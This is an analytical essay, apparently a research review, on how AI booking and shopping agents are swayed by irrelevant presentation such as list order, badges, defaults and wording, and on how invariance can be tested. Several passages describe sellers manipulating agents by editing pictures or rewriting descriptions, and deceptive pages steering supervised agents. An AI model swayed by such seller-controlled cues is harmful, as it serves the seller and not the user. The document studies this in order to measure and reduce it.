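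People and agents also had different reasons to pay attention. The agents were instructed to collect information from both pages and store it in memory, whereas human participants can skim. If people notice a message only half the time, and it shifts their choices by 20 percentage points when they do, the measured effect is 10 percentage points. People can also have very little money at stake. In the basket game, 30 points were worth one cent, so the 13-point gap between people and the best model after an early suggestion was worth less than half a cent.

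### Why the raw shift still matters

A hotel owner deciding whether to buy a badge doesn't care why it works. For 1,000 bookings like those in the first example, the badge brings 100 extra guests with the less consistent choosers and 480 with the more consistent ones.

Copies of one model also shift their choices in the same direction at the same time. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) notes that some businesses use exactly the same language model with little adaptation. If a thousand travellers misjudge a badge, many of their errors go in different directions, but a thousand copies of one agent may all make the same error. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes earlier theoretical work by Kleinberg and Raghavan, which showed that people can be worse off overall when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is better than each alternative they had.

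*When Shippers Become Algorithms* simulates a freight market in which prices, capacities and ratings respond to the agents' choices. The agents agreed extremely closely on the first day, but how long this lasted depended on the market's rules. Hotel bookings are limited in a similar way, because the Station has only so many rooms and can raise its price as they fill up.

Five of the models Kireyev tested picked the first hotel in 88% to 100% of cases, whatever it offered. Whoever sets the order of the list would control nearly all their bookings. (All five were small open models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.)

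Sellers can also tailor a listing to a particular model. When Allouah and colleagues had an AI system rewrite one product's description without inventing features, the product's share of choices didn't change significantly in three-quarters of their tests. In the other quarter it changed a lot, with gains of up to 23.6 percentage points.

### Three tests for amplification

Whether agents amplify a human effect depends on what "amplify" is supposed to measure, and three different measurements are useful.

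The simplest test for amplification uses the raw shift in choices. An agent passes if a cue moves its choices by more percentage points than it moves people's under the same conditions. Claude Sonnet 4 passes for messages in ABxLab, as do the agents in the grocery shop for defaults and labels. The raw shift is the figure a seller needs, but a larger shift doesn't show that the cue has more weight in the agent's choices than in people's.

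To measure how much weight a chooser gives the badge, researchers can raise the price of the badged hotel in steps until the chooser books both hotels equally often. In the example, this happens at a $2 surcharge, however consistent the chooser is. If it takes $2 for the typical person and $6 for an agent, the agent amplifies the effect in the stricter sense. Researchers can also vary quality instead of price. Allouah and colleagues made this kind of calculation with price for the "Overall Pick" badge, which offset a price increase of 65% for GPT-4.1, 92% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 138% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They have no human figure for comparison.

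An agent's choices can shift a lot in response to a cue even if the agent gives that cue almost no weight. If an agent always picks the cheaper hotel and uses badges only to break ties, a badge raises a hotel's chance of being chosen from 50% to 100% when prices are equal, but has no effect if that hotel costs even one cent more.

The remaining measurement is the user's loss. Suppose the badge contains no information for the traveller, and the Station is the same as the Harbour but costs more. The table shows how much each of the two choosers overpays per booking, on average, with the badge in place.

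| Extra cost of the Station | Consistency 0.8 | Consistency 8 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.55 | $0.88 |
| $3 | $1.35 | $0.36 |

The consistent chooser loses more when the badge outweighs the price difference and less when it doesn't. So researchers need to test both large and small differences between the options before concluding that agents are worse off than people.

Only an experiment with known values can measure this loss directly, and the basket game shows how much it can differ from the raw shift. Several models took the default more often than people but earned about as much. With early suggestions, the models were swayed more than people and earned less. A third version made the numbers for one randomly chosen prize cheaper to uncover. When that prize wasn't the best place to start, all eight models were still more likely than people to start there. Yet Cherep and colleagues found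 no significant difference in earnings between people and four of the models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-Mini). The other four earned significantly less.

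## Where do agents' sensitivities come from?

An agent can show the same presentation effect as people without having inherited it from human-written training text or human feedback. The network's design could favour some parts of a page over others, or the model could be drawing a sensible conclusion from how the information is presented. Better training data may not remove a preference that comes from the network's design, and stopping the model from drawing a sensible conclusion could make the agent worse.

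### Training text written by people

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of mostly human writing. That writing includes advertisements, reviews by people who bought the best seller, and reports of how people answered the disease problem. A model that predicts such text well may also choose as its writers did. Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of instructions and good answers.

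Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) compared pretraining and fine-tuning in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* by swapping the fine-tuning data of two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They fine-tuned each model separately on Tulu-2, a set of conversations, and on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. They ran each combination with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples.

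Itzhak and colleagues then scored the models on 32 cognitive biases, including framing and a preference for the status quo. Each score runs from −1 to 1 and compares answers to a neutral prompt with answers to one containing a biasing element. A positive score means a bias in the direction expected from people. They treated each model's 32 scores as coordinates, so they could check which models lay close together.

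| Models grouped by | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Fine-tuning data | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Chance | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Pretraining mattered more than fine-tuning data. Models with the same pretraining were about 11% closer to each other than to other models, compared with 4% for models with the same fine-tuning data, but the groups overlapped a lot. Versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

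This is the best causal evidence on the question, but it doesn't show that the biases came from human text. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as pretraining data, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. The fine-tuning also adjusted relatively few weights and used only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples, so fuller fine-tuning might have had a larger effect.

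The direction of the biases is also a problem for inheritance. One test measured whether a model judges a valid argument by how believable its conclusion is, as people tend to. Both models scored close to zero before fine-tuning. After their developers fine-tuned them, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32, and most of the cross-tuned models had the same sign as the developer's version of the same pretrained model. So OLMo's pretraining seems to have shaped a bias opposite to the human one, which suggests that an effect can come from pretraining without being copied from people.

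A more direct test would pretrain the same network on different texts, which Itzhak and colleagues considered too costly.

Human text also doesn't easily explain why model families differ so much. In the voting experiment by Wang and Zhang, the change of wording raised votes for option B by 10 percentage points in DeepSeek models, 38 in Gemini, 71 in Claude, 85 in Llama and 100 in Mistral. All of these families learn largely from human writing. (The comparison is observational, and the DeepSeek and Mistral figures come from only three models each.)

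### Instruction tuning, feedback and reasoning training

Later training could add human habits too. Fine-tuning examples often contain answers written by people, and preference training rewards answers that raters like. If raters favour answers that defer to experts, for example, a model may learn to give expert endorsements more weight.

An earlier study by Itzhak and others found that instruction tuning generally strengthened biases. Newer results are more mixed. With fine-tuning, T5's preference for guaranteed outcomes grew from 0.09 to 0.17, while OLMo's fell from zero to −0.13. Later training can even create a bias that people don't have, and it probably gave the chat version of Llama 3.1 its tendency to answer "no".

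The most detailed evidence on reasoning training comes from Ge and colleagues, who used their gambles to compare pairs of open models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families. One model in each pair was conversational and the other was trained for mathematical reasoning. As with the commercial models, the reasoning versions were generally less affected by how the gambles were presented.

Ge and colleagues also tested versions of Olmo 3 saved after each training stage. The table shows the fitted decisiveness of the 7B models for gains with stated odds, on a scale capped at 1,000.

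| Olmo 3 7B | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational version | 309 | 320 | 215 |
| Reasoning version | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The gap between the reasoning and conversational versions was already present after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates example answers. The developers made the conversational version by further training the fine-tuned reasoning version, so a model at the top of the scale became much less decisive after training on more examples. Ge and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning is the main source of the difference. They found no systematic effect from preference training or the reinforcement learning that followed.

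Preference training may still matter in some conditions. When the gambles appeared as lists of past payoffs, the reasoning version's decisiveness rose from 22 after supervised fine-tuning to 1,000 after preference training.

These comparisons don't show what the training changed. The reasoning versions may only have become better at calculating, and may be just as sensitive to wording when there is nothing to calculate. The comparisons also don't explain why framing effects in conversational models usually go in the same direction as in humans.

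### How a network can favour the first item, or the last

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens through many layers. In each layer, a step called attention lets every position in the sequence take in information from other positions. Attention is usually causal, so a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

Causal attention alone favours early items. Suppose a list has three hotels, each a single token, and each position draws equally on itself and every earlier position. After one layer, the first position contains only hotel 1, the second is half hotel 1 and half hotel 2, and the third contains equal parts of all three. In the second layer, the third position draws equally on these three mixtures, so information about hotel 1 can reach it by three routes, compared with only one for hotel 3.

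Real networks also have residual connections, which carry part of each position's content forward to the next layer. This favours recent items, because the last position keeps more of its original content. The table shows how much each hotel contributes to the last position in this toy network.

| Layers | Attention only (hotels 1 / 2 / 3) | Half the old content carried forward (hotels 1 / 2 / 3) |
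|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% / 33% / 33% | 17% / 17% / 67% |
| 2 | 61% / 28% / 11% | 32% / 24% / 44% |
| 3 | 79% / 18% / 4% | 45% / 25% / 30% |

In the example with three layers and residual connections, the hotel in the middle contributes least, whatever the hotels are like.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that with attention alone, and under mild conditions on the weights, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added. Position encoding, which gives the model information about where tokens stand, often works against this by weakening attention to distant tokens. In one common scheme, attention falls by a factor of e^(−m) for each token of distance. After t layers, the tokens with the most influence are then roughly

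t / (e^m − 1)

tokens back. If m is 0.1, that is 95 tokens back after 10 layers and 285 after 30, so deeper networks lean further towards the beginning.

Wu and colleagues tested whether this happens without any human text by training small networks to find a matching item among eight. The items were random lists of numbers, and the right answer was equally likely to be in any position. The networks still did better when the answer came early, and adding layers strengthened this effect. This is strong evidence that a position effect can arise without being inherited.

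In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) studied ten pretrained models, including Qwen3 8B and BLOOM 176B. They measured how much old content each layer carries forward and used this to predict how much each position influences the next word. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the average error was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for a prediction from attention alone. Many of the models gave the beginning and end of a text more influence than the middle. For five of the models, the predictions were close even though the attention part of the calculation ignored the content of the text.

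Training still plays a part, because Herasimchyk and colleagues measured the carry-over in trained models. They also leave open how influence on the next word relates to performance on tasks. The small networks that Wu and colleagues trained performed worst on the middle only when the training data favoured the first and last positions. If human writers tend to put important things at the beginning and end, models may have learned part of their neglect of the middle from people.

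Even so, this mechanism has no obvious counterpart in a person looking at a web page. It also fits Wadi and Ma's finding that agents, unlike people, were least likely to inspect listings in the middle. Where agents and people both favour the top of a list, the causes may differ, since a person may have just stopped scrolling.

Architecture doesn't fully explain order effects. In ABxLab, some models favoured the product they had viewed first and others the second. Training can also weaken the effect, since the conversational and reasoning versions of the same open model respond differently to order. The architectural theory also can't explain why adding a badge changes a choice when the product stays in the same place.

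### When a cue counts as evidence

A model that has learned what Wirecutter does has a reason to prefer Wirecutter's top pick. If agents follow endorsements for this reason, they should follow them less when the user distrusts experts. Cherep and colleagues tested this in ABxLab by giving six models short descriptions of the user. When the description said the user doesn't trust expert recommendations, the endorsement lost nearly all its effect, while price and ratings kept theirs. When it said the user highly values them, the agents followed the endorsement almost every time.

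The position effect was much harder to reduce in the shop built by Allouah and colleagues, where explicitly telling agents to ignore position changed little. This suggests that agents can adjust how much weight they give an endorsement to suit the user, but that much of the position effect is outside their control. The contrast is only suggestive, though, because the two experiments used different instructions and mostly different models.

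The effect of the user descriptions doesn't prove that agents were weighing evidence, because an agent that just follows instructions would also drop a cue that the user distrusts. Cherep and colleagues point out that one stated preference overrode almost everything else. Someone weighing evidence would normally make smaller adjustments, since a user on a tight budget may still care about quality.

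To look for the reasons behind their agents' choices, Cherep and colleagues had GPT-4o read the agents' notes and reasoning traces, the text a model writes before it answers, and list the factors that seemed to decide each choice. These factors roughly matched the effects measured in the experiment. But GPT-4o often labeled the deciding factor "other", and the suspected sequence of rating, then price, then message was hard to find in the traces.

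A reasoning trace can show that the agent registered a badge and suggest a reason to test. But the stated reason may not have caused the choice, because the model might have chosen the same product without the badge. A reason missing from the trace may still have affected the choice, since GLM-4.1v sometimes clicked a restyled listing that its reasoning hadn't mentioned.

Asking a model to explain its choice can also change that choice. In the gambles, most models followed average payoffs more closely when Ge and colleagues asked for a one-sentence explanation than when they asked for none. Asking for a mathematical explanation often made the models follow average payoffs less closely again. A model's reasoning trace therefore may not show how it would choose without writing one.

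### Looking for biases inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the activations of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B whether a prompt encourages a bias.

The first probes were more than 99% accurate, but they had learned to detect an instruction to think carefully that appeared only in the neutral prompts. Huang and colleagues then put advice in both kinds of prompt. One version said that items listed first may deserve closer consideration, and the other said that order doesn't indicate quality. Average accuracy was still 97.8%. But because the two prompts gave opposite advice, a probe could succeed by detecting which advice the prompt contained, whether or not the model followed it.

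The more demanding test was to change the activations and see whether the answers changed. Huang and colleagues took the average difference v between activations under the two kinds of prompt and subtracted a multiple of it from the model's activations h:

h′ = h − αv,

where α sets the strength of the change. This reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. However, subtracting a random direction worked nearly as well, with the learned directions doing only 1.6% better. A direction learned from one family of biases also worked about as well on the others. Much of the improvement may therefore come from disturbing the model in a general way.

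When the intervention targeted judgement biases, Qwen's scores on 25 ordinary benchmarks fell by 19 percentage points, while Llama's fell by less than one.

Even if researchers found a direction that controlled only one bias, they couldn't tell from it where the bias came from, because every stage of training changes the same network.

### Human-like choices without human limits

Theories of human bias often hold that people rely on shortcuts because their attention and memory are limited and thinking takes effort. Cherep and colleagues argue that agents take similar shortcuts without having these limits, so they suspect that the shortcuts come from training data and reward signals.

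The argument is persuasive for shortcuts that people take because they are tired or bored, since an agent that copies such a shortcut doesn't need it. But agents should show less of any effect that depends directly on tiredness, and they do respond less than people to rank when choosing which listings to open.

The argument is weaker as a general case for inheritance, because agents have limits of their own. ABxLab restricted what they could see and how many actions they could take. Agents also neglect the middle of long texts, which is a limit on attention, though not a human one. And some human responses to cues may not come from limits at all. People who keep a default because they read it as the shop's recommendation are drawing an inference, and an agent could draw the same one without copying people.

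### Which effects are plausibly inherited?

The effect of gain and loss wording is the best candidate for inheritance from people. The causal attention account doesn't explain why a model would gamble more when a text mentions deaths instead of survivors, and the direction of the effect usually matches people's. The evidence is circumstantial, because Itzhak and colleagues traced whole sets of biases to pretraining without isolating framing. On the disease problem, a model might also be repeating a famous result from its training data, which would be a very narrow kind of inheritance.

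Agents' trust in endorsements and popularity labels probably depends on human text too, because that is where a model learns what a best seller is. But if following a label is reasonable given what the agent knows, the agent is applying inherited knowledge, not showing an inherited bias.

The source of agents' sensitivity to defaults is harder to identify. An agent may keep a preselected product because it treats the preselection as advice, because it imitates people, who usually keep defaults, or because keeping it takes no click. In the results, the last would look like a human tendency even though it didn't come from people.

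The case for inheritance is weakest for position effects, because networks can develop them from random numbers. The evidence better supports later training as the source of the preference for answering "no", which doesn't resemble a human tendency. Attractive pictures sway models and people in the same direction, but the experiments compare finished models, so they can't show why.

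## Should an agent that chooses for someone ignore irrelevant presentation?

An agent that chooses for someone should ignore presentation if it really is irrelevant. An agent that books a hotel because its listing has a yellow background serves the hotel rather than the traveller. But wording, defaults and badges sometimes carry information, and some people's preferences change with the description, so an agent that ignored all presentation would sometimes choose badly. A sensitivity to presentation isn't necessarily a flaw just because the agent copied it from people, since human habits can be sensible.

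### What inconsistency can cost

*Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) makes the classic case for invariance, the principle that "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference". It ranks four principles behind the standard theory of rational choice by how hard they are to give up. Many theorists reject cancellation, which holds that a choice should depend only on the circumstances in which the options turn out differently. Some question transitivity, which holds that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Tversky and Kahneman regard the other two principles, invariance and dominance, as essential. Dominance means choosing an option that is better in at least one circumstance and no worse in any other.

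One of their experiments shows how breaking invariance can lead people to break dominance too. They asked 150 people to make two choices at the same time. One was between a certain gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The other was between a certain loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people played safe with the gain and gambled with the loss. Adding up the amounts gives these totals:

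| Combination | Result, 25% of the time | Result, 75% of the time | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain gain, risky loss | Wins $240 | Loses $760 | 73% |
| Risky gain, certain loss | Wins $250 | Loses $750 | 3% |

Almost nobody chose the combination that is $10 better in every outcome, but people always chose it when they saw the totals. An agent that made the choice most people made without the totals would cost its user $10 for certain, and the user would probably never find out.

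Tversky and Kahneman's principle requires the same choice under two descriptions that the decision maker would, "upon reflection", see as the same problem, even if the decision maker never stops to reflect. When an agent chooses for someone, the test is presumably whether the user, upon reflection, would see the descriptions as the same problem.

### What a choice of words gives away

Two descriptions can be logically equivalent and still tell a listener different things. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, point out that a speaker has to choose between the descriptions, and may choose for a reason. Suppose a speaker is more likely to use description A when some background fact C is true:

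P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C).

It follows from Bayes' rule that C is more likely if the speaker used A than if the speaker used B:

P(C | "A") > P(C | "B").

*Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie's later account of this work, describes an experiment in which participants rolled a die six times and described the result. Some had a die with five white sides and one black side, and others had one with the colours reversed. The experimenters had secretly weighted the dice so that either colour could come up often. When the rolls gave three blacks and three whites, 83% of participants reported the number of blacks if black was the rare colour on their die, and 36% did if it was the common one. People tend to mention whatever is more frequent than they expected.

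A listener can use this. Suppose someone knows that the rolls came out three and three, and thinks both kinds of die equally likely. On hearing "black came up three times out of six", the listener should put the chance that black is the rare colour at

0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36) ≈ 70%.

In the same way, a doctor who gives a treatment's survival rate instead of its death rate may be hinting that survival is unusually high. Sher and McKenzie conclude that such hints are enough to justify the usual direction of attribute framing. They say they don't know whether hints matter much in problems like the disease problem, although a preliminary experiment found that the wording there revealed something about the speaker's preference. People read full descriptions of both programmes, stated their own preference and then described the programmes to a committee. Of those who preferred the certain option,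 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble.

Defaults can carry similar hints. In *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006) ran four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving and found that defaults work partly because the choice of default can reveal the policymaker's attitude. An employee who stays with the default savings plan may be taking it as considered advice from their employer.

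However, these arguments depend on who wrote the description, and sellers write most of the text on a booking page. Suppose a description of the Station could say either that 90% of guests would return or that 10% wouldn't. An independent reviewer might use the 90% wording 80% of the time if the figure is good for the area, and 40% of the time if it isn't. If the figure is equally likely to be good or not beforehand, seeing the reviewer use that wording raises the chance that it is good from 50% to 67%. The hotel would use the 90% wording in either case, so its choice leaves the chance at 50%.

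In another experiment by Sher and McKenzie, people chose the "saved" wording more often when told to persuade a listener to pick the certain programme than when told to argue for the gamble. When speakers have a stake in the choice, their wording mainly reveals what they want the listener to choose. An agent therefore has less reason to be swayed by a hotel's phrasing than a patient has to be swayed by a doctor's.

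Sher and McKenzie replace the old principle with a narrower one, which requires descriptions to lead to the same choice only when they carry the same relevant information. Nobody can then write a fixed list of irrelevant cues, because the same sentence may be informative in a review and uninformative in an advertisement.

### Framing on purpose

Bermúdez (2022) goes further in *Against extensionality* (extensionality is another name for invariance). He claims that a framing effect can be rational even when the chooser knows that both descriptions fit the same act. One example is Agamemnon, who in Aeschylus's play must sacrifice his daughter before his fleet can sail to Troy. He would rather follow the goddess Artemis's will than fail his ships and people, and he would rather fail them than murder his daughter. Yet he knows that following Artemis's will means murdering his daughter. Bermúdez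 thinks such preferences can be fitting in a complicated situation, because each description brings out reasons that the other hides.

Critics accept the dilemma but doubt that it refutes invariance. Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, argue that Bermúdez confuses preferences between outcomes with preferences between aspects of an outcome. Agamemnon would then be weighing obedience against his daughter's life. Another commentary, *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational farming effects, and the extensionality principle* (2022), suggests treating the frame as part of what a person chooses, so that "obeying" and "murdering" are different options and invariance still holds. But if any frame can count as part of the option, then a hotel in a yellow box is a different option from the same hotel in a white one, and invariance no longer rules anything out.

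This dispute has little bearing on ordinary bookings. Bermúdez separates cases like Agamemnon's from laboratory framing effects, in which people don't realise that the descriptions are equivalent and typically retract their answers when someone tells them. A traveller who prefers "get $160 back" to "lose $20" is much more like the people in those experiments than like Agamemnon.

But Bermúdez is right that people can use frames deliberately. In one experiment from the 1970s, children could have a small treat at once or a larger one if they waited. Those told to think of marshmallows as "white, puffy clouds" and pretzels as "little, brown logs" waited 13 minutes on average, while those told to think of how the treats tasted waited five. An adult might tell an agent, "I'm saving for a deposit, so treat every upgrade as a temptation." The agent should keep to that frame, because the user chose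 it, even when a hotel describes an upgrade as a well-earned reward.

### Do agents need a stricter standard than people?

People often let irrelevant presentation change their choices, and few of us think this is wrong. The argument for holding agents to a higher standard rests on four premises, some stronger than others.

**Users can't watch every choice.** Halimeh and colleagues cite research showing that users increasingly rely on agents' output with little checking. Checking wouldn't reveal much anyway, because a traveller who looks over a booking can see that the hotel is decent and fairly priced, but not which one the agent would have booked if the list had been in another order. Watching the agent helps only partly, since people who supervised Operator still approved many of the choices that deceptive pages promoted. The premise is sound, though it applies equally to other hidden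 faults, such as misreading a refund rule.

**Sellers can exploit a known weakness.** Cherep and colleagues edited pictures by competition, which took an average of only about 17 rounds. Edits chosen to sway one model also swayed the other eight, so a seller may not need to know which model a customer's agent uses. However, people preferred those pictures too. When Allouah and colleagues had an AI system rewrite product descriptions, most of the rewrites made no significant difference, so the evidence that sellers can exploit agents is stronger for pictures than for text. Making agents ignore presentation also wouldn't stop sellers from trying to influence them. If agents ignored photographs and relied on ratings, hotels would have more reason to buy fake reviews.

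**Copies of a model make the same mistakes.** Invariance to irrelevant presentation wouldn't make their choices more varied. If a thousand invariant copies all judged the Harbour to be slightly better, they would all try to book it. But the Station could no longer win a thousand bookings by changing the lighting, and would have to lower its price or improve its rooms.

**An excuse such as limited attention affects only how much we blame whoever made a choice.** A traveller pays the same for an unwanted breakfast whether or not the agent could have avoided booking it. Halimeh and colleagues mention agents' freedom from human limits on attention as a reason to expect them to be less susceptible than people, but their own results contradict that expectation, and agents have limits of their own.

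A better version of the last premise is about effort. Tversky and Kahneman observe that people would choose the same way however the options were described if they converted every description to one standard form before judging it. Human vision does something similar automatically, so a white circle seen from the side in dim light still looks white and round. People don't do this spontaneously with options, and expertise doesn't seem to help. In a study of treatments for lung cancer, wording affected experienced physicians no less than patients. An agent that can write notes could quickly restate both versions of the Station's cancellation rule as "pay $180, get $160 back if cancelled by 2 June". We would need to test whether it then chooses consistently, but asking it to try takes the user almost no effort.

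These premises support a strict standard for cues that a seller controls and that give the user no information. They don't support ignoring everything a seller controls, because that includes the room description and the price.

### Where does presentation end?

A common objection is that nobody can clearly separate an option from its presentation. The edited hotel pictures illustrate the problem, since some of them gained fireplaces and larger windows.

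Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, study how a planner should choose for people whose choices depend on "ancillary conditions" (Salant and Rubinstein's "frames"), such as which option is the default. They suggest identifying these conditions by asking what changes when someone else takes over the choice, a test that suits agents well. If a planner has to give a person a red car or a green one, the colour means the same to the driver whoever picks the car, so it is part of the option. A condition such as "chosen by me on a Monday" changes as soon as another person chooses, so it is an ancillary condition, part of the act of choosing.

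A booking agent chooses a hotel on behalf of the traveller who will stay there. The lamps in a photo of the lobby should count if they are real, because the traveller will sit under them. The listing's yellow background and its place at the top of the list should not affect the choice, because they are not part of the stay. If editing software added the lamps, the photo is false, and the problem is accuracy rather than presentation.

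The "guest favourite" badge is a harder case, because a guest may learn something from it but doesn't experience it. Bernheim and Rangel treat the information a person has about the options as part of the choice problem, separate from ancillary conditions, so an informative badge can count as part of it. An agent can't use their test to determine whether a badge is informative, and they accept that different analysts will draw the line in different places. They also explain that without a line, every detail of the setting would belong to the option. Each option would then occur in only one choice, and a person's past choices would give no guidance about any others.

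Another objection is that users may care about looks. Many do, and an agent booking a honeymoon should study the photographs closely to judge how beautiful the room is, not how beautiful the listing is. If a hotel replaces a photograph of its terrace at noon with one taken at twilight, the agent's opinion of the terrace should change only if the new picture reveals something about it, such as how it looks at dinner.

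An agent has to read a list in some order, but invariance requires only that the site's order make no difference to the choice. Suppose, as before, that an agent books the Station in 60% of runs when it comes first and 45% when it comes second. If the agent shuffles the two hotels before reading them, the Station's chance is 52.5% wherever the site put it, so the site can no longer profit from its ranking. The agent still doesn't choose well, because the shuffle decides some bookings that the traveller's wishes should decide. Shuffling can also lose information if the site had sorted the hotels by guest rating, unless the agent reads the ratings themselves.

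### What if the user's preference depends on the frame?

The deepest objection is that there may be no frame-free preference for the agent to serve. Suppose a traveller's choices look like this:

| Available hotels | Station photographed at noon | Station photographed at twilight |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour and Station | Chooses the Harbour | Chooses the Station |
| Harbour and hostel | Chooses the Harbour | Chooses the Harbour |
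| Station and hostel | Chooses the Station | Chooses the Station |

Many behavioural economists would look for the traveller's true preference behind these choices and treat one of the photographs as a distortion. Bernheim and Rangel avoid this step. They define an "unambiguous choice relation", written P*. Roughly,

x P* y if the person never chooses y when x is available.

If the traveller also rejects the hostel when all three hotels are available, both the Harbour and the Station are unambiguously better than the hostel, and an agent that booked the hostel would be making a mistake under any frame. P* does not rank the Harbour against the Station. Bernheim and Rangel prove under weak assumptions that P* has no cycles, so any finite list contains at least one hotel that no other hotel is unambiguously better than.

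Their method can also exclude choices from the evidence, such as those made when the setting confused or manipulated the person. The agent would have good reason to disregard a choice prompted by the twilight picture if that picture hid a motorway beside the hotel, but not if both pictures showed the hotel fairly.

Bernheim and Rangel note that difficulties of this kind have led some economists, including Robert Sugden, to reject choice as a basis for judging people's welfare. If that sceptical view is right, the traveller has no real preference between the two hotels for an agent to serve. That doesn't mean the Station's photographer should decide, since the agent could ask the traveller, take the cheaper hotel or toss a coin. Invariance would still make sense in such a case, because it keeps other people's interests out of the decision.

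### Three standards on one booking page

Cherep and colleagues observe that people delegate visual choices on the assumption that the agent will choose as they would or in their best interest. Those can come apart. Suppose a site lists the Harbour and the Station in random order, and the Station happens to be first. The Station's photograph shows the real building at twilight, the Harbour's shows it at noon, and the Station has a "guest favourite" badge. An agent could follow any of these standards:

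| Cue | Strict invariance | No worse than the user | Only cues the user would endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | Ignore it | May be swayed if the user does no better | Ignore it |
| Twilight photograph | Ignore the lighting | May be swayed if the user does no better | Probably ignore the lighting |
| "Guest favourite" badge | Ignore it | May be swayed if the user does no better | Follow it if guests' ratings earned it |

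Strict invariance here means that only the room, the price and the terms may affect the choice. It is the easiest standard to check and the hardest for a seller to get around, and it is plainly right for order and background colour. But if the site gives the badge to the top-rated tenth of its hotels and the agent can't see the ratings, ignoring the badge means discarding the best evidence on the page. Tversky and Kahneman's principle doesn't require this, because a page with an informative badge presents a different problem from a page without one. An agent that follows their version, though, has to judge which cues are informative, and strict invariance was attractive because it avoided that judgement.

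Doing no worse than the user sounds modest and fair. It is also measurable, given people who face the same page. But an agent can meet this standard while presentation causes nearly all its mistakes. Suppose the two rooms cost the same and the Harbour is worth $10 more to the traveller, and that these invented figures describe how they choose:

| Chooser | Books the Station, plain page | Books the Station, page as displayed | Average loss, plain page | Average loss, page as displayed |
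|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller | 30% | 45% | $3.00 | $4.50 |
| Agent | 2% | 40% | $0.20 | $4.00 |

The agent passes because it loses less than the traveller on both pages, even though the display increased its average loss twentyfold. The comparison is useful for judging whether this traveller gains by delegating, but it is a poor guide to whether the agent is good enough. Similarly, a patient wouldn't be satisfied with a doctor who was as easily misled by wording as the patient is.

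Under the endorsement standard, whether a cue is acceptable depends on what the user would think of it after learning how it affected the choice. Few travellers would be happy to learn that an agent chose their hotel because it came first in a randomly ordered list. Most would accept the influence of a badge based on guests' ratings but object to one that the hotel had bought. This standard is close to Tversky and Kahneman's reference to reflection, and it gives the most sensible answers of the standards discussed here.

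Some evidence suggests that people sort influences this way. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, gave 597 Americans a report that girls and boys perform equally well at maths. One version stated that girls do just as well as boys, which subtly makes boys the standard, and the other swapped the two groups. Participants then chose which group was naturally more skilled and identified the part of the report that had influenced them most.

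| Participants | Chose boys after "girls do as well as boys" | Chose boys after "boys do as well as girls" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not cite the comparison | 77% | 35% | 42 points |
| Cited the comparison | 51% | 29% | 22 points |

Holmes and colleagues found that the wording had about half as large an effect on people who recognised the comparison as an influence. A second experiment found no such reduction when the groups being compared had no stereotype, such as people from Montana and Wyoming. People seem to have discounted the influence when they objected to what it implied, not whenever they recognised it. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to notice the wording, so those who did may have differed in other ways. Even among those people, a 22-point effect remained, so an agent might apply a user's considered view of a cue more steadily than the user could.

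That view can be hard to find out. Users who can explain their wishes clearly will get more from such an agent than those who can't, an inequality that Cherep and colleagues also raise. A user's answer may also depend on how the question is worded. "Should I consider how inviting the hotel looks?" and "Should I let flattering light affect my choice?" could both be about the twilight photograph, and a user might well answer yes to the first and no to the second.

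An agent can limit the problem by asking about a cue before the user knows which hotel it favours, and counting the cue as endorsed only if the user accepts it under both descriptions. This applies Bernheim and Rangel's rule to cues instead of hotels. The twilight lighting would then not count, since the user accepts it under only one description. An agent can't ask its user two questions about every feature of every page, so it also needs a rule for cues it hasn't asked about. It can reasonably ignore order, background colour and unexplained defaults, because a user who wants them to count can say so.

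## How can invariance be tested, and what improves it?

An agent passes a test of invariance if changing the presentation shifts its choices by less than an agreed margin and it still responds to real differences between the options. Finding no significant difference isn't enough. Rewriting what the agent reads has worked better than telling it to disregard the wording, though rewriting can remove information the user needs.

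### An old idea from software testing

Software testers often can't say what a program's correct output is, but they can check that it stays the same when the input changes in ways that shouldn't matter. They call this metamorphic testing. For example, a program that finds the cheapest flight should return the same fare whether the flights are sorted by date or by airline. The method suits agents because nobody can say which of two decent hotels is the correct one, but most people would agree that a yellow background shouldn't affect the choice. The main difference is that an ordinary program usually gives the same output every time, so a single mismatch reveals a fault, whereas an agent may change its answer even when nothing on the page has changed.

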